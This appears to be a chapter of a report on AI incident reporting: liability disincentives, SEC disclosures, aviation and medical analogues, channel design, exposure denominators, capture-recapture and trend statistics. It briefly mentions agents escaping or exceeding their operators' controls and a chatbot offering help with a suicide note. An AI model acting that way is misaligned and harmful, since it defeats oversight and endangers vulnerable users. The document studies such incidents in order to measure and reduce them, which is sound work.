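The AIID's founder, Sean McGregor, hoped from the start that companies would collect incidents and share them. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) gives a legal explanation for why this has hardly happened. Someone who sues for damages has to prove harm, and an incident record describes a harm and often its cause. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand the other's relevant documents, a process called discovery. An engineer's honest account of a failure could therefore become the best evidence against the company, so the people who understand AI failures best have a strong reason not to write about them. McGregor thinks the risk is growing because courts are starting to treat software as a product that can be defective. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction,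 with about 2,000 similar cases pending.

One weakness in this argument is that companies already hold plenty of damaging documents. McGregor points out that many collect "incident analogues" such as user complaints and bug reports, and plaintiffs can demand those. A company that received 500 complaints about dangerous advice and never looked into them might do worse in front of a jury than one that investigated. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national incident database, argues in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that a company must show in court that it acted reasonably, and that taking part in shared safety monitoring gives it evidence of that. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, warns in the same article that reporting could lead to litigation.

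They can both be right, because a record helps a company that fixed the problem and hurts one that knew about it and did nothing. Companies that find problems faster than they can fix them should therefore fear records most, and at present that probably includes all the leading AI developers.

Drug manufacturers also face large product liability claims, but they report adverse reactions because the law requires it. McGregor's argument therefore explains the lack of voluntary sharing much better than it would explain a failure of mandatory reporting.

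The disclosures of 2026 are only weak evidence against McGregor. OpenAI and Anthropic published embarrassing details without a court order, but hardly anyone could have sued for damages over a tip marked as spam or visa applications that nobody processed. A harder test would be whether the companies publish equally frank accounts of conversations that came before a suicide, where the families may be suing them. On the evidence so far, fear of lawsuits probably has less effect on reports of agents escaping their controls than on reports of injured users.

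McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements in a way that doesn't add to their liability. This could well make products safer, but nobody outside the company could count the incidents. McGregor advises governments to begin with AI security incidents, because officials and companies are used to sharing information about security flaws. That seems politically realistic, but a collection limited to security would leave out wrongful arrests, biased credit scores and most chatbot harms.

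### What companies told their investors

Listed companies in the United States must disclose matters that a reasonable investor would consider important. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, measured how often AI incidents appear in these disclosures. They started with the 1,389 incidents dated 2019 or later in a copy of the AIID from 27 July 2026, and could link 307 of them to 21 US-listed companies. For each linked incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and special reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) over the next 12 months, using a plan they had registered beforehand.

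| Most specific disclosure in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A resulting lawsuit or investigation only | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Most of the seven cases in the first two rows involved money or legal proceedings. Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for closing its algorithm-driven home-trading business, and General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring item for Cruise, its robotaxi company. Companies disclosed none of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content, and none of the 57 involving generative AI errors.

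General warnings have become common in the same period. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), an analysis of more than 30,000 filings, found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4 per cent in 2020 to over 43 per cent in 2024. These warnings are of little use for finding incidents. In 84 of the 278 cases with only general language, that language matched both the technology and the harm.

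The study does not show that the companies broke any rule. No US law required them to disclose AI incidents as such. And more than half of the 307 incidents involved Alphabet or Meta, which are so large that few single incidents would matter to their shareholders. The study also can't show how many incidents companies conceal, because every incident in the sample was already public. The sample leaves out private companies, which included OpenAI and Anthropic throughout the period.

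The count of seven disclosures is also a little uncertain. A second coder disagreed with the first about all three cases in the legal category, and Chincholikar and Chawla put the true total at between five and seven. To check for missed disclosures, they read every relevant filing for 40 of the other incidents and found none. However, only 20 of those 40 came from the group of 278, so the check can't rule out about 39 missed disclosures in that group. Even if the search had missed that many, companies would have disclosed only 15 per cent of the incidents.

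Anyone compiling AI incidents can't rely on securities filings. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, propose that the SEC define which AI incidents are material, building on its 2023 rule for cybersecurity incidents. This would help investors learn about major service failures, but a wrongful arrest that costs the software company almost nothing would still not count as material.

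### When candour looks like danger

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI and Anthropic searched their old logs and published some of what they found. Someone who followed the news in the autumn of 2026 could easily conclude that these two companies had the most dangerous agents in the industry. That may be true, since they build some of the most capable ones, but a developer that never searched its logs would have had nothing to publish and would have looked safer.

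McGregor told Bloomberg Government that, without good government statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm caused by the least responsible one. Compulsory reporting only partly solves this because, like voluntary reporting, it makes companies with poor monitoring look safer.

The same confusion can arise inside one company. Suppose 200 incidents happen in a year and staff report half of them, so the count is 100. Management then sets a target of 80 for the next year. Staff could meet it by preventing 40 incidents and still reporting half of the rest, or by preventing none and reporting only 40 per cent. If they prevent 40 and report three-quarters of the remaining 160, the count rises to 120, which is 50 per cent above the target even though the product is safer and the record is more complete.

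Executives' bonuses and government contracts therefore shouldn't depend on the raw number of incidents. Better measures would be the time from an event to its discovery, and the share of known incidents that the company found before an outsider did. A company could manipulate these too, but hiding incidents would be riskier, since each one that an outsider uncovered would lower its score.

### What other industries have tried

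| Remedy | Effect on completeness | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential reports with limited immunity | Adds many near misses and honest mistakes | Towards people who want the protection |
| Mandatory reports from manufacturers | Good for serious harms that the manufacturer hears about | Towards firms that handle complaints well |
| Penalties for failing to report | Adds events that someone else might reveal | Against firms that monitor closely |
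| Whistleblower channels | Adds a few concealed cases | Towards firms with unhappy or well-protected staff |
| Reports from users | Adds harms that the company cannot see | Towards popular products and harms in the news |

The best-known confidential scheme is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since 1976 for the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots and air traffic controllers send NASA reports of mistakes they have made or seen, and NASA removes the names before sharing the reports. If the FAA learns of a mistake another way, a pilot who reported it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence. The protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, and pilots can't use it if the FAA has found that they broke its rules in the previous five years.

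*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) credits the scheme with significantly improving safety culture in aviation, but cites a report by Connell, who ran it. The scheme clearly brings in accounts of mistakes that the FAA would otherwise never hear about. It doesn't produce a usable count, because pilots have more reason to report a mistake when a controller may have noticed it than when nobody did. NASA warns users of the data that the number of reports on a problem does not show how common it is.

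Aviation also gets more complete records by letting many kinds of people report. The FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of staff, including mechanics and flight attendants. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's systems capture 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most of the reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports and added details to another 7 per cent. AI incident reporting is unlikely to become this complete soon, because an applicant can't see the bias in a credit score, whereas a bird strike often leaves physical evidence on the aircraft.

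Medicine relies more on mandatory reporting. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires drug manufacturers to report serious adverse reactions. Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must also report problems with medical devices. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily, and according to Gailmard and colleagues, healthcare providers who do so are protected from civil liability.

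A manufacturer can report only the reactions it hears about, though, and it usually hears about one because a doctor or patient connected a symptom with a drug and reported it. Doctors are more likely to make that connection for a rare and striking reaction than for a headache. The compulsory system therefore has the same gaps as the voluntary reports it depends on. An AI law that applies only to developers will have this problem too, because OpenAI can't report a harm that the user never mentions.

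In medicine, a partnership of academics and regulators called RADAR has filled some of the gaps by investigating individual drug reactions since 1998. It found harmful effects of cancer drugs and blood thinners that clinical trials and passive surveillance had missed. Gailmard and colleagues, drawing on the project's own publications, report that it found some of these effects faster than the FDA did alone. For AI, a university team with access to chatbot logs could do similar work on a few serious cases a year, without needing complete reporting.

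Penalties for failing to report work best when the regulator has another way to find out about an incident. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to the US road safety regulator for failing to report fully on a crash in which one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian. The crash happened on a public street in San Francisco and put the pedestrian in hospital, so Cruise could not hide it for long. A penalty deters much less when the only evidence is in the company's own logs. If companies must report only what they know, a penalty also gives them a reason not to look for incidents. Deliberate ignorance would be harder if, as GovAI proposes, the law specified which data developers must preserve and required more reliable ways to trace an action to a particular agent.

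When a company conceals an incident, an employee may be the only person who can reveal it. California's SB 53 protects some employees who disclose catastrophic risks, mainly those whose job is to assess or manage those risks. A single disclosure can justify an investigation, but the number of disclosures depends on how many employees know about a problem, how angry they are and whether they can afford to lose their jobs.

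Users could supply far more reports. Wei and Heim describe a study of an emergency room in which healthcare staff identified most of the new incidents, but patients, their families and the hospital's risk managers identified others. Since 2023, China has required providers of generative AI to give users a way to report problems. Users know what happened to them but rarely know which version of a model they were using, and a news story about one harm can prompt many people to report the same thing at once. Their reports are good for finding unfamiliar harms but not for comparing products with very different numbers of users.

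### Immunity for the careless

Immunity could let negligent companies escape punishment. A developer might skip basic safety tests, report the resulting incident before the deadline and avoid a fine. Gailmard and colleagues reply that the protection should apply only to companies that report promptly and openly, and never to wilful negligence or misconduct. This excludes the worst cases, but most carelessness isn't wilful, and the ASRS protects pilots who were merely careless.

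A better reply is that the authority loses nothing by promising not to punish a company for a near miss it would otherwise never have heard about, and it gains useful information. When the authority would have heard anyway, as with a death or a break-in that the victim has announced, immunity spares the company punishment and the authority gets nothing in return. Lawmakers should therefore limit immunity to near misses and minor incidents that the authority did not already know about.

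Lawmakers should also be stricter with AI companies than the FAA is with pilots. A careless pilot is normally on the aircraft, so he has a strong personal reason to avoid another mistake. An AI company bears only part of the harm from its products and may have saved money by taking the risk. It could also report the same fault every month without fixing it, so it should lose its immunity if it doesn't make the repairs it promised.

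Protecting companies from a regulator's fine would not protect them from the lawsuits that worry McGregor. Lawmakers could stop plaintiffs from using the incident report in court but leave them free to obtain the logs and question the engineers. American law already has a similar rule for National Transportation Safety Board accident reports in claims for damages. Victims would still have the underlying evidence, and losing the use of a convenient summary seems fair if the summary would not otherwise exist. GovAI recommends only pilot schemes for safe harbours, which is sensible because there is so little experience of using them with AI companies.

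### Designing the channels

Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine industries, from nuclear power to dams, and identified seven choices a designer must make. The first is whether the purpose is to learn from failures or to hold companies accountable for them. They found that systems rarely manage both, because a pilot or a company will not volunteer a mistake to an agency that may impose a fine for it. They suggest running separate systems for each. The table shows one way to make the seven choices for AI.

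| Choice | Channel for learning | Channel for accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Preventing repeats | Holding companies responsible |
| Who reports, and to whom | Staff, companies and users, to a body that cannot punish | Companies and victims, to a regulator |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights and security | The same |
| How far the risk went | Hazards and near misses as well as harm | Harm, and the most serious near misses |
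| Enforcement | Voluntary | Mandatory |
| Reporter's identity | Confidential | Known to the regulator |
| What happens next | Anonymised lessons for the industry | Audits, orders and fines |

Existing AI laws mostly belong in the right-hand column. In October 2026, three US agencies, including the standards agency NIST, published voluntary practices that are closer to the left-hand one. Hoefer reports that these practices include channels for sharing near misses and incidents in which an agent exceeds its operator's controls without affecting anyone outside. The same month, a White House task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it began designing a process for reporting them to federal officials. Companies will probably have lawyers write their reports if the same report can reach both people who want to learn and people who want to punish.

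Gailmard and colleagues argue more broadly for a government system of adverse-event reports, modelled on those for drugs and aircraft. Testing before release can't reveal every failure, companies know far more about their products than regulators do, and regulators have little money. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed, had a budget of $10 million in 2024. Collecting reports is cheap compared with licensing or auditing every model. Because a real event triggers each report, a company also has less freedom to choose which risks to discuss than it has in its SEC filings.

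Gailmard and colleagues recommend mandatory reports from developers for a narrow set of severe events, and voluntary reports from anyone for other incidents. Existing agencies would handle AI failures in their own fields, so a faulty medical device would be reported to the FDA. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* also combines mandatory and voluntary reports, but would send them to an independent body. The main disagreement is over near misses. GovAI wants reports of near misses to be mandatory, while Gailmard and colleagues fear that a broad duty to report would produce too many trivial reports.

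On the most capable models, GovAI has the better argument, because voluntary reports would come mainly from companies that are already careful. Companies could report minor near misses as quarterly totals, which would avoid a flood of reports, and add a confidential account of any that seem instructive. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that, to judge how large a risk is, the agency would also need figures on how much people use the models.

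## Turning counts into rates and estimating what is missing

The number of AI incidents on record for a year is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per use × reporting probability

Suppose people use a chatbot 100 million times in a year, it causes two harms per million uses, and 5 per cent of those harms reach a database. The next year they use it 300 million times. The developer has halved the harm per use, but journalists have become more interested, so 10 per cent of harms now reach the database.

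| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 100 million | 300 million | × 3 |
| Harms per million uses | 2 | 1 | × 0.5 |
| Total harms | 200 | 300 | × 1.5 |
| Share recorded | 5% | 10% | × 2 |
| Records | 10 | 30 | × 3 |

The count triples, although the chatbot is half as harmful per use. Dividing the count by exposure corrects for the growth in use, but the rate is still one record per ten million uses in both years because better reporting cancels out the drop in harm. To find the harm per use, an analyst also needs the probability that a harm is reported.

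That probability differs between companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. A small firm in Indonesia could therefore have a more harmful product than Google and still have a lower recorded rate.

### Choosing what to divide by

*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) calls missing exposure data the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. Driverless cars are the main exception, because regulators can find out how many miles they drive. For medical AI, the paper considers three possible denominators: software outputs, decisions clinicians make in response to recommendations, and patient encounters in which AI is active.

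The choice makes a large difference. The table imagines a hospital where six patients come to harm in a year.

| Denominator | Number in the year | Rate | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each output | 2,000,000 | 3 per million | Whether anyone saw the output or acted on it |
| Each assisted decision | 30,000 | 2 per 10,000 | Cases where the software should have raised an alarm and didn't |
| Each patient encounter | 10,000 | 6 per 10,000 | Whether AI played a central part or a trivial one |

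A manufacturer would probably prefer the first rate, and could improve it without helping any patient. If its software updated a risk score every five minutes instead of every hour, it would produce twelve times as many outputs and the rate would fall by 92 per cent.

The number of assisted decisions is usually the best denominator, because these are the occasions when AI could have changed a patient's care. Hospitals could count them if their electronic records marked them, but Santoro notes that most records don't. The number of patient encounters is the easiest to approximate from existing data, and is perhaps the denominator a patient would care about most.

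A good test of a denominator is whether doubling it would double the expected harm if the system stayed the same. The number of companies using a product usually fails this test. Santoro cites an estimate that 99 per cent of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI shapes at those companies. Choosing a denominator for deepfakes is even harder, because the harm could depend on how many fakes people make, how many people see them, or how many chances a fraudster has to use one.

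Santoro also wants hospitals to break down the denominator by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, since an average can hide a group that fares much worse. An average can also show a false trend. Suppose adults have 90 million conversations with a chatbot, with one harm per million, and teenagers have 10 million, with ten harms per million. The overall rate is 1.9 per million. If adults then have 290 million conversations and nothing else changes, the overall rate falls to 1.3, although neither group is safer.

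### Usage data for chatbots and agents

AI companies publish some figures on how much people use their products, but few on how often people use them in ways that could lead to a particular harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, collects the main public series for 2023 to 2025: weekly users of ChatGPT, monthly users of Google's Gemini, daily messages to ChatGPT, tokens (fragments of words) processed by AI models, and business spending on access to models.

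None of these is a good measure of exposure to a specific harm. Someone who asks ChatGPT for one recipe and someone who talks to it all night each count as one weekly user. Tokens increase when models write longer answers, and spending depends on prices as well as use. The series also grow at different speeds. ChatGPT's weekly users nearly tripled during 2025, while in Trout's data its daily messages grew 5.8-fold between 2024 and 2025. If incidents had quadrupled, the rate per user would have risen while the rate per message fell.

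Trout and colleagues combined the series into an index of use, which grew about 19-fold in two years. Their index of incidents grew less than fourfold, so the ratio of incidents to use fell by about 80 per cent. Under-reporting alone would explain this fall only if the probability that an incident was reported had dropped to a fifth of its 2023 level. That would be a large change, although Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting has grown.

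The greater weakness is what the index counts as an incident. It averages AIID records, lawsuits, accounts that Anthropic banned, and several kinds of moderation report. A ban may prevent harm, and a company that looks harder for abuse will ban more accounts. The only comparison that uses incidents and usage from the same company shows a much smaller improvement. OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025, and their ratio to messages fell by only an eighth. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, describes the exercise as a rough check on direction. It is reasonable evidence that use has grown faster than recorded incidents, but the 80 per cent figure shouldn't guide policy on any particular harm.

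For a chatbot, a more useful denominator would be the number of conversations in which a given harm could occur. OpenAI has published something close to this for suicide. In October 2025 it said about 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 850 million weekly users, that would be nearly 1.3 million people a week. Companies could publish similar figures for medical questions or conversations with children. They would have to state which classifier produced each figure, because a new classifier could suddenly change the denominator.

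Hours of operation are easy to collect as a denominator for agents' incident rates, but a faster agent can do more damage in an hour. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) uses a better unit by counting actions that change something in the agent's environment or send data out. These actions can be hard to count from logs. When Theodoro gave an agent a tool that could run many operations in one call, the agent used it for most of its actions, and the logs showed only the calls. A regulator should therefore ask for the number of operations and separate those that affect outside systems from the rest.

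### When the rate falls but harm grows

For their question about chatbots and self-harm in the United States, Mengesha and colleagues also estimated exposure and harm without relying on incident reports. A harmful response is again one that encourages suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fails to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
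| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

By these estimates, chatbots became much safer per conversation, but there were 1.6 million more harmful conversations.

Mengesha and colleagues began with ChatGPT's weekly users, scaled up to include other chatbots, took the American share, and applied OpenAI's 0.15 per cent. They judged from OpenAI's own tests that about 60 per cent of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October. OpenAI ran those tests on deliberately challenging conversations, so 60 per cent is probably too high for ordinary ones. It could be too low for companion chatbots such as Character.AI, which are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users. Allowing roughly for such errors, the researchers estimated a 59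 per cent chance that exposure rose while the rate fell, a 10 per cent chance that both rose, and a 32 per cent chance that the data were inconclusive.

The yearly totals also don't show how the numbers changed during 2025. The same method gives about 130,000 harmful conversations in January 2024 and about the same number in December 2025, even though seven times as many people were using chatbots by then. The total for 2025 is high mainly because use grew quickly before the safer models arrived. If OpenAI's tests are a fair guide, both the rate and the monthly total were well below their peaks by the end of the year.

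A developer deciding whether to release a new model needs the rate, because it shows whether the model behaves better than the old one. A school choosing between two chatbots also needs the rate, preferably for teenagers. A crisis line deciding how many staff to hire and a government deciding how much to spend on the problem need the total. A regulator usually needs both, because a product whose rate halves while its use grows fourfold is safer but harms twice as many people.

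### Two incomplete lists

Mengesha and colleagues could avoid relying on incident reports because OpenAI had published relevant figures. No similar figures exist for most harms, so an analyst has to estimate how many incidents the records miss.

Capture-recapture uses two incomplete lists of incidents to estimate how many are missing from both. Biologists use the same method to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch is marked. For incidents, the equivalent is the share of the second list that also appears on the first.

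If one list has 200 incidents and another has 150, and 60 appear on both, then the first list contains 60 of the second list's 150, or 40 per cent. If it also contains 40 per cent of all incidents, the total is 200 / 0.4 = 500. The general formula is:

estimated total = (first list × second list) / incidents on both

The two lists together contain 290 different incidents, so if the estimated total of 500 is right, about 210 are missing from both. Allowing only for chance error, the total could range from roughly 420 to 580.

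This works only if appearing on one list makes an incident no more or less likely to appear on the other. The AIID and the OECD's AIM don't meet that condition because both depend on the news. Suppose 1,000 incidents occur and newspapers report 300 of them. One database picks up two-thirds of those (200), and the other independently picks up half (150). They will share about 100, and the formula gives 200 × 150 / 100 = 300. That is a good estimate of how many incidents newspapers reported, but it leaves out the other 700.

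The problem is worse if one list copies the other, as MIT's tracker copies the AIID. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), which describes a dataset of aviation accidents, had to drop a planned capture-recapture estimate because the dataset already included the two lists meant for checking it.

Even with separate sources, the estimate will usually be too low if some incidents are easier to find than others. A robotaxi crash in San Francisco may appear on every list, while a biased credit score appears on none. The crashes produce a large overlap, which makes the lists look more complete than they are.

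Other errors make the estimate too high. If an analyst fails to match 20 of the 60 shared incidents because the two databases describe them differently, the estimate rises from 500 to 750. The estimate will also be too high if people who complain to a company accept confidential settlements and never speak to journalists, because the company's list and the newspapers' list will then share too few incidents. Theodoro found that several such faults, including poor matching, could ruin an estimate without any sign of the problem in the result.

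A better pair for AI would be news reports and a source that doesn't depend on them, such as hospital records or insurance claims. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) applies a more elaborate version of the method to several sources on deaths at sea. It estimates that the records include 62 to 81 per cent of the deaths and miss between about 6,200 and 15,700. A range that wide is still useful to a government. The AI Incident Database warns on its website that nobody can extrapolate the total number of AI incidents from its records, and capture-recapture with AIM would not change that.

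### Surveys and audits

A more dependable way to find the reporting probability is to look for every harm in a sample of people or events and count how many reached the official record. Tam, Rodrigues and colleagues did this for stomach infections in *Longitudinal study of infectious intestinal disease in the UK (IID2 study)*. They followed 6,836 people in 2008 and 2009 for up to a year each. Participants reported every week by email or postcard whether they had had diarrhoea or vomiting, and the researchers asked those who had been ill for a stool sample.

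The study found 274 cases per 1,000 people per year. For every case in the national statistics, there were about 10 visits to a family doctor and 147 cases in the community. The statistics therefore captured about 0.7 per cent of community cases, though this share varied greatly by infection.

| Infection | Community cases per reported case | Share reported |
|---|---|---|
| All stomach infections | 147 | 0.7% |
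| Norovirus | 288 | 0.3% |
| *Campylobacter* | 9.3 | 11% |
| *Salmonella* | About 5 | About 20% |

The official statistics therefore gave the wrong idea of which infection was most common. In 2008, laboratories in England and Wales reported about seven times as many *Campylobacter* cases as norovirus cases. In the community study, norovirus was about five times as common as *Campylobacter*. Norovirus usually passes quickly, so few people with it see a doctor. A chart of AI incidents by category could be just as misleading if fatal robotaxi crashes are much more likely to be reported than bad medical advice from chatbots.

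This variation also makes it wrong to multiply a whole database by one number. For example, multiplying the reported *Campylobacter* cases by 147 would overstate the actual number of cases about 16-fold.

Surveys have their own errors. Only 9 per cent of the people whom Tam and colleagues invited took part, and they were older and better off than the population. Including possible cases nearly doubled the rate, to 523. The period a survey asks about can matter even more. *Estimating the Incidence of Acute Infectious Intestinal Disease in the Community* (Viviani, van der Es and colleagues, 2016) reports a telephone survey from around the same time that used the same definition. The answers implied 533 cases per 1,000 people per year when interviewers asked about the past 28 days, and 1,530 when they asked about the past seven. People probably forget older illnesses, and some may wrongly place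 an earlier illness within the past week. A survey that asks whether someone has "recently" lost money to a voice-cloning scam will have the same problem.

A reporting probability also goes out of date. Between the mid-1990s and 2008–09, stomach infections in England rose by 43 per cent while visits to family doctors about them fell by half, according to the Food Standards Agency's *The second study of infectious intestinal disease in the community (IID2 Study)*. Someone who counted only the visits would have thought infections were falling. *The Third Study of Infectious Intestinal Disease (IID3 Study) in the Community* (Rowland, Sexton and colleagues, 2026) is measuring the ratios again because patients now often seek advice online, laboratories use more sensitive tests, and infants receive a vaccine against rotavirus. AI products and reporting habits change much faster, so an estimate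 of the reporting probability for chatbot harms might stay accurate for a year or two.

For chatbots, an audit of conversations would be more reliable than a survey, because users often don't know that an answer was wrong. A simple random sample would be inefficient, because if one conversation in a million is harmful, reviewers who read 100,000 have about a 90 per cent chance of finding none. It is better to have software flag suspicious conversations and then sample from both the flagged and the unflagged ones.

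Suppose the software flags one million conversations out of 100 million. Reviewers read 1,000 of these and find 50 harmful ones, which implies about 50,000 among the flagged conversations. They also read 10,000 of the 99 million unflagged conversations and find none. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the software could still have missed almost 30,000 harmful conversations. If users reported 500 harms over the same period, the reporting probability was between about 0.6 and 1 per cent.

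The company could do most of this itself, but an outside auditor should choose the sample and check some of the reviewers' decisions. The auditor would need strict privacy rules, since the conversations that matter most are often the most personal. Even a good audit would miss harm that happens after the conversation, such as an illness that gets worse because the user followed bad advice. Researchers would have to contact users or link their conversations to medical records to measure that harm, and many users would reasonably refuse.

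Where a fairly complete record of all harms exists, such as a register of deaths, Graunt's method of looking for an unexplained excess is cheaper than a survey or an audit.

### Correcting for late reports

Some incidents are missing from the counts only because they haven't been reported yet. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, found an average delay of 170 days between driverless-car incidents and their reports in the AIID. A few very late reports raise this average considerably, since the curve they fitted to the delays has a median of about 17 days. For deepfakes after 2021, the median was one day. A chart of the past few months will therefore include almost all deepfake incidents but omit many driverless-car incidents, so deepfakes' share of the total will look too large.

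An analyst can correct for incidents that are added late by checking how complete earlier counts were at the same age. Suppose a database had 150 incidents for 2023 by the end of January 2024, and 200 two years later, so the first count was 75 per cent complete. If the database has 300 incidents for 2025 by the end of January 2026, the corrected figure is 300 / 0.75 = 400. That is double the 200 for 2023, whereas the uncorrected 300 is only 50 per cent higher.

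This requires the date on which each incident entered the database. The AI Incident Database's page on reporting lag measures the time from an incident to the first published report about it, but leaves out the time before an editor adds the record. Atherton's roundups give the entry date to within about three months, and old copies of the database would be better.

The correction assumes that delays stay the same. If the editors have hired help and this year's count is already 90 per cent complete, dividing it by 0.75 will give too high a total. A special search for old cases, like the one in Kosovo, causes a similar error because it makes earlier counts look less complete than they would have under normal procedures. Correcting each type of incident separately helps if there are enough cases. Correcting for delay doesn't add the incidents that nobody will ever report, so an analyst still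 needs the probability that an incident is ever reported.

### Whether AI made the difference

Even a perfectly measured incident rate could mislead people about AI's effects. Santoro points out that the rate of bad outcomes per AI-assisted decision can't show whether AI caused them, and that finding out would require a controlled comparison with unassisted care. If doctors used AI mainly for their sickest patients, for example, the rate could be high even if AI caused none of the bad outcomes.

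| Patients | Harmed with AI | Harmed without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 32 of 800 (4%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Mildly ill | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 8 of 800 (1%) |
| All | 33 of 1,000 (3.3%) | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) |

Overall, patients treated with AI are harmed almost twice as often, yet both severely and mildly ill patients do better with it. An analyst who knows how ill the patients were can correct for severity. But doctors may also choose when to use AI for unrecorded reasons, so the best evidence would come from a trial that randomly selects which patients' doctors get the software.

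The same difficulty arises with suicides that follow conversations with a chatbot. If ten in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year, which is close to the world average, about 85,000 of ChatGPT's 850 million weekly users would die by suicide in a year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Many of them would have used it shortly before they died. A transcript in which the chatbot offers help with a suicide note is strong evidence about that case, but the number of users who died is very weak evidence on its own. Some other users may be alive because a chatbot persuaded them to call a friend, and no incident database records them.

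Mengesha and colleagues say that a full analysis should subtract the harm that AI prevents by replacing something worse. If robotaxis injure 12 people over a certain distance, and human drivers would have injured 20 on the same streets, the robotaxis have prevented eight injuries, although a database will record 12 incidents. The 12 injured people may still have a good claim for compensation, particularly if they are cyclists who would have been safe around human drivers.

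A fair comparison also requires that incidents be about equally likely to be reported on both sides. Robotaxi companies in California must report even minor collisions, while many human drivers who scrape a parked car don't report it. Comparing all recorded collisions would make the robotaxis look worse than they are. It is better to compare injuries serious enough that a hospital would record them regardless of who was driving.

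Chatbots have no such obvious comparison, because people who talk to one about suicide differ from those who don't. A company could measure the effect of a safety update by giving it to a randomly chosen half of its users first and comparing how often the two groups receive dangerous answers. This wouldn't show whether users would be better off without a chatbot, since both groups would still have one.

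## Reading trends and spotting new harms

Suppose a database records 20 chatbot incidents one year and 28 the next. A headline would call this a rise of 40 per cent. But even if nothing about chatbots or reporting has changed, the count will vary from year to year by chance. If incidents happen independently at a steady average rate, the typical chance variation in a count (its standard deviation) is about the square root of the count. For the difference between two years, the analyst adds the counts first:

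√(20 + 28) = about 6.9

The rise of 8 is therefore 8 / 6.9 = 1.2 standard deviations, and statisticians usually want about 2 before they treat a change as real. If each of the 48 incidents had been equally likely to fall in either year, a split at least this uneven would occur about 31 per cent of the time. The figures are consistent with anything from a 20 per cent fall in the underlying rate to a 150 per cent rise, so they don't show that the rate of chatbot incidents is stable either.

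The AIID's yearly total rose by 129, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. The same calculation gives a standard deviation of about 24 for that difference, √(233 + 362), so the rise is more than five standard deviations and too large to be due to chance.

Real incidents are less independent than this calculation assumes. One fraudster may run several scams, and a journalist who has written about one deepfake will look for others. Abraham and colleagues found that the variance in the monthly number of deepfake incidents was about 1.85 times what it would be if the incidents were independent. With that much clustering, the standard deviation for the chatbot example grows from 6.9 to about 9.4, which makes the rise of 8 even less remarkable.

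Anyone who looks at many categories will also find some striking changes that are due to chance. With 20 categories and the usual 5 per cent test, one false alarm is to be expected on average. A category that stood out because of a chance peak will probably fall back the next year, and people may wrongly credit the fall to a policy introduced in between.

### Phases borrowed from epidemics

Abraham and colleagues tried to get more information from incident records by sorting months into phases, much as health officials describe the stages of an epidemic. They based each month's phase on how far its level was from the average for the whole series and whether the three-month trend was rising.

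| Phase | Level | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | No incidents | – |
| Rare occurrence | Low | Rising |
| Rapid expansion | Any | Rising |
| Endemic unmitigated | High | Flat or falling |
| Endemic mitigated | Medium | Flat or falling |
| Rare mitigated | Low | Flat or falling |

The rules for rare occurrence and rapid expansion overlap, and the labels imply more than the measurements can support. "Mitigated" suggests that someone acted to address the harm, but the rule is based only on the level and the trend.

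The phases work poorly when incidents are rare. The AIID's driverless-car series averaged about 0.6 incidents a month, so a month with one incident was 0.44 standard deviations above average. That month counts as "high" if the threshold is 0.3 but medium if it is 0.5. Moving the threshold between those values switched 26 months, a fifth of the series, between "unmitigated" and "mitigated".

### Driverless cars in California

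California offers a rare chance to check the AIID against a compulsory record. The state's earlier rule, *Reporting Collisions* in the California Code of Regulations, required companies testing driverless cars to report any collision on a public road that damaged property or hurt someone within ten days of the collision. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AIID's driverless-car incidents.

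| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation between the monthly counts | 0.123 |
| Highest correlation after shifting one series by up to six months | 0.199, at two months |
| Months that both series put in the same phase | 15.3%, against 9.7% expected by chance |
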